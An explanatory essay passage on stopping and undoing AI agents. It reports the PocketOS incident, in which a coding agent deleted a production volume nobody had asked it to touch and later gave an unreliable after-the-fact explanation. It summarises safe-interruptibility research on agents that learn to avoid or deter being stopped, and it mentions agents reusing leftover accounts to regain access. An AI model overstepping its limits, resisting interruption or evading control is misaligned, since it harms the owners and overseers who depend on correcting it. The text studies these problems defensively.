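Crane relies heavily on the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the trial copy. This is weak evidence about the cause, because the model wrote the explanation afterwards, when Crane asked for one, and a model can produce a plausible confession whatever led to the action. The record of the agent's commands is better evidence, and it includes a deletion that nobody had requested. An automated reviewer like the one in Claude Code would probably have blocked that command, but PocketOS was using a different product, Cursor.

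### Stopping an agent without teaching it to avoid being stopped

Stopping an agent that is still learning can change what it learns to do. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of the job, going outside is worth only 0.5 on average, so it learns to stay indoors even though the owner wanted the boxes brought in.

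Here the robot only neglects some boxes, but a more capable agent that learned the same lesson might disable the button. Orseau and Armstrong therefore want an agent to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, and call such an agent safely interruptible.

They first change what an interruption is. Instead of treating it as an event in the robot's world, like rain, they treat it as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour. Let π(*a*|*s*) be the probability that the robot would choose action *a* in state *s* by itself, and let σ(*a*|*s*) be the probability while it is interrupted, when it might always stand still. *I*(*s*) is 1 if somebody has pressed the button and 0 otherwise, and θ is the probability that pressing the button works. The robot then takes action *a* with probability

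θ *I*(*s*) σ(*a*|*s*) + (1 − θ *I*(*s*)) π(*a*|*s*).

The robot is safely interruptible if its policy π still approaches the best policy for a world without interruptions as θ rises towards 1, even though people keep interrupting it.

Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Suppose it is outside, where carrying a box is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0. A standard method called Q-learning values a situation by the best action available there, so being outside is worth 1. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action the robot actually took next. Half the time it stood still, so being outside is worth 0.5. Sorting inside is worth 0.6, so the Q-learning robot goes out and the Sarsa robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by having it use the action the robot would have chosen if nobody had interrupted it.

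The button can't work every time at first, because a robot that people always stopped at the door would never learn what carrying boxes is worth. One schedule that meets the conditions of the proof sets θ to 1 − 1/√*n* after *n* visits to a state, so the button works 90% of the time after 100 visits and 99% after 10,000. The failures are acceptable if the robot only gets wet, but not if it could run somebody over.

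A safely interruptible robot also learns nothing from being stopped. It will keep going out in the rain, and somebody will have to fetch it each time. The owner has to teach it about rain separately, for example with a penalty, as in the methods for learning side effects. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has given the robot the right reward. If an employee stops an agent because its goal is wrong, safe interruptibility leaves the wrong goal in place.

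The proofs cover agents that keep a table of values for a limited set of states, and one idealised agent that nobody could build. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, can easily be made safe in this way. Developers commonly train language-model agents with these methods, so the result may not hold for them.

### Agents that learn from one another's interruptions

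With several learning agents, making each one safely interruptible is not enough. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Both cars earn rewards for speed and lose a little for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, which deters Adam from braking even though his controls still work. If he then needs to brake on a snowy road, he can't do so safely.

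Bob never interrupted his own car, but it learned from the interruptions of Adam's car, and a method designed for one agent doesn't cover that case. The original definition also assumes that a best policy exists, but with several agents, the best policy for one depends on what the others do.

El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore set a weaker requirement with two parts. Interruptions must never prevent the agents from continuing to try every action in every state. And what an agent learns from a given action, in a given state and with given earlier estimates, must not depend on how often people interrupt. This protects each step of learning, but doesn't guarantee that the agents end up behaving well. If there are several stable ways for the agents to work together, interruptions can still push them towards a particular one.

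Whether agents meet the second requirement depends on what they can observe. Suppose two robots at the tool-hire company can lift a heavy generator together for a reward of 1 each, but get nothing if only one lifts. Either can instead sort tools alone for a reward of 0.6. A supervisor stops robot 2 in half the attempts.

If robot 1 observes both robots' actions, it learns that lifting together is worth 1 and lifting alone is worth 0. These values are correct no matter how often the supervisor steps in. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that such agents meet the paper's definition if they use a method like Q-learning and explore enough. But robot 1 still has to guess whether robot 2 will lift next time. If it bases the guess on how often robot 2 lifted before, the interruptions still influence its choice. The researchers leave this problem open.

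If robot 1 observes only its own actions, lifting seems to work half the time, so it values lifting at 0.5 and goes back to sorting. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that agents that observe only their own actions fail to meet the definition even in very simple games. They solve this by sending every agent a signal whenever anyone interrupts one of them. The agents then discard that step and learn only from uninterrupted steps, so robot 1 again finds that lifting is worth 1.

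Larger groups have to discard a greater share of their steps. If people interrupt each agent independently in 5% of steps, ten agents can learn from 60% of the steps, but 100 agents from only 0.6%. The signal also has to reach every agent, which is easy in one company's warehouse but hard when the agents belong to different firms.

The decision to interrupt a step must also come before its outcome. If a supervisor marked steps as interrupted because they had ended badly, the robots would discard the experience they needed and learn that generators never fall. The proofs also assume that every agent can observe the system's complete state and keeps a table of values, as in the work on single agents. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks, which today's agents run on, to later research.

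### Undoing what an agent has done

Even when an agent stops perfectly, its files, messages and payments remain, as do any accounts it created and anything other agents did in response. In July 2026, OpenAI's staff had to clear away such leftovers after agents had used them to regain access.

Orseau and Armstrong touch on the related problem of scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown at two every morning. An agent should not resist these, but it should prepare by finishing or pausing its work. An agent that learns as if nobody will ever stop it has no reason to do this. The tool-hire company may therefore need two kinds of stop, one that acts instantly and one that first lets the payments agent confirm a booking it has already charged for.

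Restoring a backup can create new errors, because other systems have changed since it was made. When PocketOS temporarily restored its three-month-old backup, Crane found that newer customers were missing from the database but that Stripe, the payment company, was still billing them. He expected the mismatch to take weeks to fix. He and his customers were able to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails only because those records were stored outside the deleted volume.

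The tool-hire company would face the same problem on a smaller scale. If it restores last night's database at noon, it recovers the 412 deleted customers but loses every booking made that morning. To reverse only the harmful changes, it has to know which changes those were and what followed from them. A system of several agents that people can restore would need to record at least:

- every action, with its time, the agent that took it, the exact command and the credential it used;
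- the earlier value of whatever the action changed, in a place where no agent can delete it;
- the message or data that prompted the action, so that staff can trace everything that followed from one misread email;
- every effect outside the company, such as an email, an order or a refund, and what could make up for it;
- every account, password and token that an agent created, copied or read, so that staff can cancel them;
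- every agent that another agent started, with its version, its notes and any jobs it has scheduled;
- points in time at which the records of all the agents agreed with one another.

The last item prevents the agent from repeating work it has already done. Suppose the payments agent sends forty refunds at half past eight, and the company later restores it to its state at eight o'clock. The restored to-do list still contains all forty refunds, so the agent will send them again unless the company checks the list against the bank's record before restarting it.

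Staff also need to restore things in the right order. They should first stop all the agents, because one still running may delete the restored records again. Next they cancel the credentials, repair the data and correct the notes that agents keep for themselves. Then they deal with the outside effects, which they can usually only compensate for. They can ask a refunded customer to pay again, or apologize for a wrong cancellation, but the customer may already have hired a generator elsewhere.

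Companies need to rehearse restoring from backups before they depend on it. Crane believed he had recent backups. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that he had not known Railway kept them in the same volume as the data. He would have found this out if he had once deleted a test volume and tried to restore it.
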